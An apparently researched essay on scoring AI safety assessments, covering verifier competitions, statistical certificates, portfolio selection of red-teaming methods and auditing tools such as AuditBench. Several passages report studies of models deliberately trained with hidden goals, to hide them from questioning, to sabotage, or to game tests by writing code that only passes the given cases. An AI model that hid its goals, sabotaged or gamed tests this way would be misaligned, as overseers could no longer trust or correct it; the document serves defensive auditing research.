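Broken test cases are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems in that coding benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI later withdrew its endorsement of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding flaws in roughly 30% of its tasks.

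In a safety assessment, the equivalent might be a garbled request or a judge that can't recognise a harmful answer. The model may also pass for now only because it doesn't know how to do what was requested, in which case a more capable successor with the same safeguards may fail.

When no method succeeds on a request, an assessor can check whether the test case works by sending the request to a version of the model without safeguards. If that version gives a harmful answer and the judge flags it, the test case works, and the safeguards have resisted the methods tried so far. Otherwise, somebody should read the request and the response before calling the model safe. The assessor should also check requests on which every method succeeds, since a judge that misunderstands a request may flag every answer to it.

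Recording what each method tried helps with the remaining possibility. A dash in the results table means that a method ran and found nothing, so a method that never ran or stopped early needs a different mark. The assessor also needs to record failures found outside the portfolio. In 1996 a specialised prover called EQP solved the Robbins problem, but TPTP still rated it 1 in 2023 because no general-purpose prover had solved it. An assessor who used the same rule could label a request "unsolved" even though an expert had already broken it by hand.

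Even a stronger label than "unsolved," such as "infeasible" (having no solution), can be wrong. MIPLIB lists infeasible problems separately, and according to its change log, one of them, supportcase22, turned out to have a solution. Problems labeled only as unsolved are often solved later. Of 5,563 TPTP problems that no prover could solve when they entered the library, provers had solved 1,009, or 18%, by 2023. In less than eight years, solvers also settled nearly half of the 134 problems that were open when MIPLIB released its 2010 edition.

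For requests 9 and 10, the report should therefore give the date, the methods and the number of attempts, so that a later assessor knows what is left to try. An example is "A, B and C each made fifty attempts in March and found no failure."

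## Whether proofs and attacks belong in one score

More attempts on requests 9 and 10 could still produce a failure. A proof can show that failure is impossible, which no number of unsuccessful attempts can do. An assessor with both kinds of evidence must decide whether a proof on one test case and a successful attack on another should count towards the same total.

### Limits from both sides

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. A sound verifier's proof therefore settles a test case, just as a successful attack does.

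Suppose that verifiers prove V of N test cases safe, attacks break B of them, and U remain undecided. Then

V/N ≤ share of cases that are truly safe ≤ 1 − B/N

The two limits differ by U/N. New attacks can only lower the upper limit, and new verifiers can only raise the lower one. AutoAttack's robust accuracy is an upper limit of this kind.

Verifiers can't handle requests to a large language model, so suppose the ten test cases are properties of a small image classifier instead. Methods A, B and C break the first eight, as before. The assessor adds a verifier, which proves case 9 and times out on case 10. The true failure share is therefore 0.8 or 0.9, whereas without the proof it could also have been 1. The best-of-portfolio result is 8 with or without the verifier, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the verifier proved anything.

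Counting settled cases gives 9 out of 10, which is misleading in a different way. A model gets the same score whether a verifier proves nine of its properties or attacks break nine of them.

The limits hold only if the proofs and attacks concern the same property. An attack that changes pixels by more than ε doesn't contradict a proof about changes up to ε. The failures must also be real, which is easy to check for an image classifier. With a language model, a judge's false alarms can push the measured share of failures above the true share.

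### Ten points for a proof, ten for a counterexample

VNN-COMP, the neural-network verification competition, uses one score for both kinds of answer. In 2025 a tool got 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample, nothing for no answer, and −150 for a wrong answer. If a tool is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile on average when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 150/160 = 93.75%

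That is a low standard for something called a proof. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only when it has proved it, but the rules also admit unsound tools. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its designer calls its verdicts that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound".

In practice, the confidence needed to claim a proof can be even lower. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if its counterexample works. This protects well against false alarms, but it means a false proof loses points only if somebody produces a valid counterexample. If that happens with probability c, the expected score for claiming a proof is 10 − 160c(1 − p). With c at one half, the claim is worthwhile above 87.5% confidence. If c is below 1/16, it is worthwhile at any confidence.

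Deciding which counterexamples work was difficult because computers round the numbers inside a network. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another, so they scored the 2025 competition twice. The official ranking required an exact violation on the organisers' machine, while the alternative allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

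| Tool | Official score | Score with tolerance | Wrong answers, official | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swap places, and the number of wrong answers rises from 62 to 495. The count includes claimed violations with no counterexample attached.

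The change in NNV's score comes from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 properties of image classifiers. Under the official rules, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have got credit for opposite answers on at least 19 properties. With the tolerance, the organisers counted exactly 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains only properties that are false by design, with counterexamples that are hard to find. NeuralSAT still received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18 under the official scoring. The alternative scoring counted all 30 as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using the known answers in such cases, which would catch false proofs even if no other tool found a counterexample.

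### A perfect score with unsolved cases

The organisers normalise the final scores. On each benchmark, they divide a tool's points by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so a benchmark with a thousand properties counts no more than one with twelve. If the best tool solves only 3 of 100 properties, it still scores 100, and a tool that solves one scores 33.

With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN got the highest possible score, 1,600 points from 16 benchmarks. It left 124 of 2,699 properties undecided, or about 5%, but they were concentrated in a few benchmarks. The table shows its results on three of the 16 and on a vision transformer benchmark from the competition's second track, all of which were scores of 100.

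| Benchmark | Proved | Broken | Undecided | True failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 433 | 647 | 0 | 60% |
| Image classifiers with short time limits (CORA) | 22 | 131 | 27 | 73% to 88% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 29 | 71 | 14.5% to 50% |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 125 | 0 | 75 | 0% to 37.5% |

These ranges describe the chosen properties and don't measure how often the networks fail in general. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple verifier could prove safe. For the vision transformers, it also excludes images on which a standard attack succeeded, so the absence of broken cases is little evidence that those networks are safe.

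Normalisation also makes a tool's score depend on other tools' results. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 under the official rules because NNV's 190 supposed proofs set the maximum. When the organisers counted 19 of those as wrong, α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100, although its answers hadn't changed.

A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, which weakens the penalty for false proofs. On safeNLP, SobolBox gave 628 right answers and 403 wrong ones under the alternative scoring, for a total of −54,170. Just 42 wrong answers were enough to cancel all the points from its right answers, so the other 361 did not lower its score.

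This is a serious problem for anyone who pools verifiers. If an assessor counts a case as proved when any verifier claims a proof, one unsound tool can add many false proofs to the table, just as an unreliable judge can add many false failures. Pooling is otherwise attractive, because good verifiers often succeed on different properties. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured marginal contributions and Shapley values and found that the leading verifiers strongly complement each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many properties that the other couldn't.

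### The 2026 competition

The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon on July 24, 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA.

Vibecheck was a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The university's older verifier, nnenum, came 11th. SuperSimple, which came ninth, is a deliberately minimal program that first tries a standard attack and, if that fails, one family of proof techniques. Its designer offers it as a baseline for showing which benchmarks have become too easy.

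The scoring stayed the same, but the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the property's conditions exactly. The counterexample then earns full points if the network's output on the organisers' machine violates the property or falls short of a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth. Only an exact violation can be used to penalise a rival's proof.

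Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in a borderline case. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and point out that many verifiers analyze networks in exact arithmetic while real networks run with rounding. The rule seems fair to toolmakers, who shouldn't lose 150 points over a rounding error. But a safety assessor has no reason to give points to both answers, and should list the case as undecided and record the hardware and software used.

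### Checking the evidence for a verdict

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Checking a proof is harder, and VNN-COMP doesn't require tools to supply one that others can check. In SV-COMP, the competition for programs that verify ordinary software, each verifier backs up its verdict with a file called a *witness*, as Beyer and Strejček describe in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. For a violation, the witness describes how the program goes wrong. For a proof, it usually supplies facts about the program that make the proof easier to reconstruct. A separate program, a *validator*, then uses the witness to try to confirm the verdict.

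| Answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds | +2 | −32 |
| The property fails | +1 | −16 |

Where the rules require a witness, a correct answer scores nothing unless a validator confirms it. A correct proof earns twice as many points as a correctly reported violation, and a false proof loses twice as many as a false alarm. These differences cancel out when a verifier decides whether to answer, because both kinds of answer are worthwhile above the same confidence level, 16/17 (94.1%). In a safety assessment, a false proof is probably worse than a false alarm, because people stop testing a case once they believe it is proved. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would require a penalty 999 times the reward.

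A verifier gets 15 minutes of computing time per task. In 2026 the organisers cut the validators' time for checking a proof from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve. Validators still can't check every verdict. For programs that use arrays or floating-point numbers, for instance, the competition has no supported format for proof witnesses, so it accepts a verdict that matches the known answer. An assessor testing a new model can't do this, because there are no known answers to compare against.

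SV-COMP also avoids the normalisation problem. When it combines categories, it divides each score by the number of tasks instead of by the best tool's score, so solving 3 tasks out of 100 counts as 3 out of 100 even if no tool did better. In SV-COMP's published results for the category that checks whether programs never reach an error, the winner, CPAchecker, scored 12,866 out of a possible 23,331. Negative totals stay negative. Infer, a tool the organisers ran without its developers' involvement, scored −131,447 in the same category.

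Finally, SV-COMP publishes separate rankings for proofs and violations as well as a combined one. The ranking for proofs was new in 2026.

| Place | Combined | Proofs only | Violations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UAutomizer | UAutomizer | Symbiotic |
| 2 | CPAchecker | Goblint | CPAchecker |
| 3 | Symbiotic | Mopsa | UAutomizer |

Someone who wanted a good tool for proving programs correct would miss Goblint and Mopsa if they looked only at the top three in the combined ranking.

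Checkable proofs for neural networks exist, but they can be large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) removed unnecessary steps from one verifier's proofs. Their best method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and 30% to 88% faster to check, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Vibecheck's success makes that goal more pressing, because a bug in a verifier can produce a false proof, and people may not have read an AI-written verifier closely enough to find the bug.

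### How far verification reaches

The largest network in the VNN-COMP benchmarks is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Its 18 properties cover input changes that range from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 inputs. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other.

A transformer can apparently be much harder to verify than its size implies. The vision transformers that left 75 properties undecided have fewer than 80,000 parameters. They use the same basic design as today's language models, but they had to be narrow, with only two or three layers, for verifiers to have a chance. The comparison with VGGNet16 isn't clean, because the properties and time limits differ.

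Verifiers can also handle some networks that control machines. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers a friendly competition in which the property to be checked concerns both a network and the physical system it controls, so each of the network's outputs affects its next input.

safeNLP is the VNN-COMP benchmark closest to a chatbot. It uses two small classifiers, one for recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then generate rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and other rewordings may fall outside the box.

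Verifying a large language model would also require someone to write the property as a formula, and "the answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon" isn't one, unlike "no pixel changes by more than ε." A verifier could at best prove that a particular classifier never flags the answer, and that proof would carry over all of the classifier's mistakes.

### What a statistical certificate guarantees

Proofs are not feasible for large language models, so an assessor can instead offer a *statistical certificate*, an upper limit on how often a model fails on inputs drawn at random from a stated source. Li and colleagues calculated such limits for coding agents in 2026.

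Some neural-network verifiers already use a related technique, *conformal prediction*. Suppose we feed a network 999 random inputs and record how close each output comes to violating the property. If we draw one more input in the same way, its output is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. The chance that it is worse than all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over the samples we might have drawn. The method works for a network of any size or design because it relies only on how we chose the inputs.

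A probabilistic guarantee doesn't cover an input that somebody chose on purpose, because a network may be right on nearly all small random changes to a picture and still be wrong on a carefully selected one. NNV and its 2026 successor n2v both include conformal methods, and their developers state that the guarantees are only probabilistic. That may be how NNV claimed 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 when rival tools could find counterexamples to some of the same properties. Under the competition's rules, however, a probabilistic claim earns the same 10 points as a proof.

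For a language model, the random inputs would be prompts from a generator, perhaps one that disguises harmful requests by scrambling their letters. After n independent clean prompts, the 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 clean prompts, u is about 1%, so an attacker who draws 50 new prompts could still have a 39% chance of success. Certifying that such an attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time would take about 14,900 clean prompts.

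A certificate applies only if the judge catches the failures and the released model has the same instructions, settings and safeguards as the one tested. It therefore doesn't belong in the "proved" column. The test case should stay undecided, with a note that gives the generator, the limit and the confidence level.

### When to keep three numbers

A combined score makes sense for ranking general-purpose verifiers. Nobody knows in advance whether a new property is true, so a verifier needs to be good at both proving properties and finding counterexamples. The organisers should still publish separate counts of proofs and counterexamples, and they should prefer SV-COMP's way of combining categories to VNN-COMP's.

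A report on a model should give the numbers of properties proved, broken and undecided whenever the undecided cases could change the decision. Suppose a regulator accepts a network if it fails on less than 40% of the vision-transformer properties. The true failure share is at most 37.5%, so the network passes however the undecided cases turn out. If the limit is 10%, the network might pass or fail, and the regulator needs to know that 75 cases are undecided. On safeNLP, every case is decided, so the failure share of 60% is enough.

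Attacks alone are sometimes enough to reject a model. If at most five of the ten test cases may fail, the eight known failures exceed the limit, and the proof of case 9 doesn't change the result. If the developer then repairs the network so that the attacks no longer work on those eight cases, the proof of case 9 no longer applies, because the network has changed. The assessor has to run the verifier again before counting any case as proved.

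## Choosing tools under a budget, and why an added tool can hurt

A developer who repairs a model has to test it again, and every method costs money. An attack program mainly uses computing time, while an expert may charge for weeks of work. An assessor who can't afford every method can use an earlier results table to choose. Under what computer scientists call a *greedy* rule, the assessor first buys the method that found the most failures, then keeps adding whichever method found the most failures that the ones already bought missed. This works well for methods that run separately, but it can go wrong when one investigator gets all the tools.

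### Buying the largest gain first

In the ten-request example, A and B tie for first with six failures each. Suppose the assessor buys A. B would then find no new failures and C would find two, so the assessor buys C next and never buys B. An assessor who instead bought the two methods that find the most failures on their own, A and B, would find only six failures in total.

The greedy rule is reliable because the best-of-portfolio result has *diminishing returns*. If the set T contains every method in S and perhaps some others, then for any new method i

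perf(S ∪ {i}) − perf(S) ≥ perf(T ∪ {i}) − perf(T)

S misses every failure that T misses, so any new failure that i catches when added to T would also be new when i is added to S. Functions with this property are called *submodular*.

Following the rule doesn't always produce the best portfolio. Suppose method L finds failures on requests 1 to 5, M on requests 6 to 10, and N on requests 1 to 3 and 6 to 8. An assessor who follows the rule and can run only two methods starts with N, which finds six failures, and then adds L or M, which finds two more. The total is eight, but L and M together would have found all ten.

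There is a limit to how much the rule can lose. Let OPT be the largest number of failures that any k methods could find, and suppose the greedy portfolio has found g so far. The best k methods would add at least OPT − g new failures between them, so at least one of them would add a k-th of that number. The greedy choice adds at least as many, so each purchase closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k purchases,

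greedy result ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT

This is 75% of the best possible result for two methods, 70% for three and 65% for ten. It never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The guarantee applies only to the table the assessor used to choose tools. The next model may fail in different places, and a method that did well by luck in that table will look better than it is.

### Different prices and different lengths of run

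When prices differ, always buying the method that finds the most new failures per dollar can produce a much worse portfolio than the budget allows. Suppose the budget is $20,000, a program costs $1,000 and finds two failures, and an expert costs $20,000 and finds thirty. The program finds more failures per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for the expert.

A simple remedy is to compare the greedy portfolio with the best single method the assessor can afford, and keep whichever finds more. This secures at least 32% of the best possible result, because the greedy purchases and the first choice that would exceed the budget together reach at least 63%, and one of the two must account for at least half of that.

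An assessor also has to decide how long to run each method. Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026), in *How Sequential Algorithm Portfolios can Benefit Black Box Optimization*, studied a similar choice for programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. They used past results to divide a fixed budget among independent runs. A plain greedy rule gave the whole budget to one long run, because a longer run never does worse, so they penalized each run by a small amount that grew with the square of its share of the budget. With a budget of 10,000 function evaluations on 24 test functions, their portfolio scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.62 for the best single program.

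Dinu and colleagues also tried building the portfolio in small, equal steps, but this did worse. A program that needs a long run before it makes any progress is never chosen this way. Similarly, an assessor who buys red-teaming one day at a time might never hire an expert who needs a week to understand the model. The researchers chose and scored their portfolios on the same past results, so the gains on new problems could be smaller.

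Solver competitions give some idea of how many methods a good portfolio needs. In *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, Dang (2022) searched for the best set of each size among MiniZinc Challenge entrants. These are the results for one track in 2021, as a percentage of what all the entrants achieved running in parallel.

| Solvers in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
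| Share of full performance | 49.8% | 62.0% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 95.6% | 100% |

The best partner for the winner, OR-Tools, was Yuck, which had come second to last in the official ranking. In each year from 2019 to 2021, every best set in this track contained the next smaller one, so the greedy rule would have found them all. The 63% guarantee doesn't strictly cover Dang's score, which also rewards speed and solution quality. In 2021 the third solver added more than the second, which couldn't happen if the greedy rule were applied to a count of failures.

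### An investigator with more tools can find less

The greedy rule also assumes that adding a method never hurts. This is true when the methods run separately, but may not be when one investigator must choose among several tools and decide what to believe. An extra solver could likewise hurt SATzilla, the program that chose among solvers.

*AuditBench* tested this on its 56 models with planted behaviours. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. Each configuration ran 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

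Three of the tools make the target produce unusual text. *Prefilling* forces it to begin its answer with chosen words, *user sampling* makes it write the user's message, and *text completion* has it continue text outside any conversation. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the responses. Another tool supplies the 50 transcripts that Petri rated most suspicious. *Honesty steering* alters the target's internal numbers to make it more honest and shows the investigator the normal and altered answers side by side.

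| Tools available | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three plain versions | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench* gave about 37% for chat alone. The researchers later found that an error in the training data had taught some targets to write imaginary replies from the user. They retrained those targets and repeated all the experiments.

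The investigators could have ignored the extra tool and relied on chat, so a result below chat's 35.5% suggests that the tool hurt their performance. The 13-point drop with honesty steering is far too large to be luck. The drop with Petri is less certain, at about twice its standard error if we treat the runs as independent.

### What the average hides

Petri's overall result combines a large gain on some behaviours with a large loss on others. The table shows two of these behaviours, each planted in four targets.

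| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that might lead to harm to animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Total | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |

The two investigators have almost identical totals but do well on different behaviours. Suppose these rates are accurate and an assessor can run only two investigations of each target. For the first behaviour, two investigations with chat alone would succeed at most 46% of the time. One with chat alone and one with Petri would succeed at least 64% of the time, because the Petri investigation has a 64% success rate by itself. For the second behaviour, the mixed pair would succeed at least 94% of the time.

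The assessor should therefore consider using Petri in a separate investigation, even though giving its transcripts to the only investigator lowers the average. These results also come from Petri's default scenarios, which mostly give the target a chance to commit sabotage. Few of the planted behaviours involve sabotage, so scenarios written to find planted behaviours might do better.

The context an auditor receives can also affect what it elicits. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reported this after giving Petri's auditor model different resources for testing coding agents, including access to a codebase. An assessor should therefore give each combination of auditor and resources its own row in the results table.

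### Useful beside chat, redundant beside other tools

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". *AuditBench* trained one target to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because the features led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did much better on the same target, so the improvement over chat alone is not enough reason to choose the sparse autoencoder.

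The next table is calculated as if the observed rates were the true probabilities and an assessor ran each of five configurations once, independently. The marginal contributions and Shapley values use the chance that at least one run succeeds in place of perf(S).

| Configuration | Successful runs | Standalone result | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 of 16 | 6% | 0.002 points | 1.5 points |
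| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 | 50% | 0.02 points | 13.4 points |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 88% | 0.2 points | 26.6 points |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 of 16 | 94% | 0.3 points | 29.2 points |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 of 16 | 94% | 0.3 points | 29.2 points |

A greedy buyer, who picks whichever tool adds the most at each step, would start with one of the scaffolded tools. The other scaffolded tool would then add 6 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 3 for the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder's Shapley value of 13.4 points is fair credit for a tool that works half the time. But it is a poor reason to buy the sparse autoencoder as the fifth tool, because adding it to the other four configurations raises the chance of success by only 0.02 points, to 99.98%.

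This is only one target, and a different tool did better on another. Two of the targets with weaker training against confession had a habit of gushing over Anthropic researchers. Chat rarely revealed the habit and none of the tools that use a model's internals helped, but scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on the other. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A tool that finds what chat and several other tools miss is worth more to a portfolio than its average implies.

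*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) shows the same thing in a search for faulty benchmark questions. Five models looked for known flaws, first using only the questions and then also using summaries of how an AI agent had tried to answer them. The summaries raised one model's success from 45.8% to 66.7%, but some of the others gained nothing or got slightly worse. The share of flaws found by at least one model rose by only one flaw, from 83.3% to 87.5%. The summaries are probably worth paying for if an assessor has only that one model, but they would add much less for an assessor with all five.

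### Evidence that never becomes a finding

Researchers often test a tool without an investigator because this is cheaper. *AuditBench* did this in two ways. In the first, a model received all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the second, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator. *AuditBench* calls this a *tool-to-agent gap* and suggests three explanations.

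The investigator may hardly use an added tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's response with words the target would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded versions of these tools seem to work better largely because they choose the prompts themselves and try many of them.

A tool can also take attention away from something more useful. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that only had chat. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only investigators almost never considered. Targets under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those confessions.

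Finally, the investigator may see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

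The second of the two low-effort tests is especially lenient, because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out what the behaviour is. Before buying a tool, a laboratory should test it with the investigator who will use it.

Planted behaviours might exaggerate or hide a tool's value, so it helps to look at natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary models and changed the prompts to find their causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread what a short program did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two misleading parameters, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

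They then gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's internal activity. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This was true for two target models and for agents from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools, but it didn't succeed.

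The agent did use the tools, but Karvonen and colleagues found that irrelevant or misleading outputs offset the useful ones. They caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools might do better on behaviours such as a model deliberately fooling its grader. They also suggest that reports should distinguish findings that only the tool revealed from those a reader could get from the transcript. This is a sensible test of what a tool adds, since the transcript is usually available anyway.

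### The best tool depends on how the fault got there

*AuditBench* planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. It also used two kinds of training against confession, a weaker one and a stronger one that penalised confessions. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on targets trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on those trained on example conversations with the stronger training.

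Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of targets trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the targets trained on examples. A model trained on documents about its own faults may well reveal them when it continues text. Real faults probably don't often arise from such training, so 58% may be far too optimistic for a real assessment.

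On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Greedy selection based on the overall figures would choose scaffolded text completion first, but the results on the hardest group give little reason to add any tool. We don't know which group is most like a model with a fault that nobody planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that how well tools work on planted behaviours depends strongly on the training method. The paper measures how often each model shows its behaviour, because a model that shows it more often may be easier to catch for that reason alone.

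Some readers took the results as bad news for tools that inspect a model's internals. One commenter on the announcement of *AuditBench* noted that the targets had learned to resist questioning but not inspection, so inspection should have had an advantage. Another replied that the results are evidence mostly against today's tools, and less against tools that work quite differently. The second view seems fairer, but an assessor can only choose among existing tools.

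Even the gain of 2.1 points may be due to chance. Each tool had 224 runs on the hardest group, so the standard error of its success rate could be as high as 2.8 points. If none of the twelve tools helped, the best of them could still easily appear to add 2.1 points.

Choosing the best tool separately for each target makes this worse. Suppose all 13 configurations have a true success rate of 25% on a target, so each is expected to succeed in 4 of 16 runs. The luckiest configuration will still succeed in about 7 on average. An assessor can avoid this by using eight of the runs to choose a tool and the other eight to measure its success rate.

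### Pooling many investigators

Running several investigators and combining their reports should help if each one tends to chase its first idea. In 2025, Anthropic tested an AI investigator on a model with a hidden goal. The investigator could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on early ideas. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

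If the investigators' successes were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time. But somebody also has to recognise which report is right. The 42% includes that step, as do the results from Sparkle's working selector, whereas a best-of-portfolio calculation assumes that a correct report is always recognised. Anthropic also used this hidden-goal test while developing the investigator, so success on a new model might be lower.

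Pooling also produces more false leads. An investigation in *AuditBench* can end with ten guesses, and wrong ones aren't penalised. An assessor who ran each of the 13 configurations once would have up to 130 guesses to check, without knowing whether any was right. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Assessors should count the work of checking a method's reports as part of the work of using it.

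Including some normal models in the test would show how often investigators raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an AI auditor on five models. Together they identified all three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, and two harmless models are too few to measure false alarms.

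### Four human teams and one hidden goal

People tried the hidden-goal problem before Anthropic gave it to AI investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high ratings from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and taught the model about them through fake articles and papers. They also trained it to hide its goal.

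Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The hours below show how long each team worked before giving up or discovering that the model had information about the invented flaws.

| Team | Access | Found the hidden goal? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | yes | 31 |
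| 3 | Model and training data | yes | 10 |
| 4 | Messages to the model only | no | more than 70 |

A best-of-portfolio score would record only that at least one team found the goal. Each team's marginal contribution is zero, because at least two other teams found it. Neither score shows that the three successful teams had the training data and the fourth didn't.

Team 1's short time is partly the result of selecting the fastest person, so it overstates how efficient sparse autoencoders are. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. A member in New York solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the California-based team had woken up, so the organisers made that person a separate team and let the others continue. The others had the same tools and took 31 researcher-hours. Marks and colleagues also found that a simpler search of the training data could have replaced the sparse autoencoder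 in the fastest solution.

Team 3 didn't use sparse autoencoders or any other access to the model's internals. It used prefilling to make the model start writing private notes, noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the data for those words. But it found the fake documents slightly earlier, by searching for an invented name that kept appearing. That method probably wouldn't work in a real audit.

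People followed false leads too. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, a side effect of the fake documents. Some looked for coded messages in the unnecessary facts the model added to its answers.

Anthropic's AI investigators also depended on both interpretability tools and searches of the training data to solve this problem. The investigators in *AuditBench* had no training data to search, which may be one reason sparse autoencoders helped them so little. A human or AI investigator who can search the data can use an unusual feature to find the document that explains it.

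Team 4 could in principle have succeeded, because the model would describe the invented Oxford study to anyone who asked about it by name. The team came from outside Anthropic and the exercise had only four teams, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, more than 70 hours of work didn't make up for the missing data. An outside assessor who can either pay for more hours or negotiate access to the training data should probably try to get access first.

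## What laboratories report and what rules ask of them

In their system cards, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly give each method its own section and then reach an overall verdict in words. They do use the best-of-portfolio idea, but usually within one method, by reporting the share of test cases on which at least one of many tries succeeded.

### Five tests of one risk

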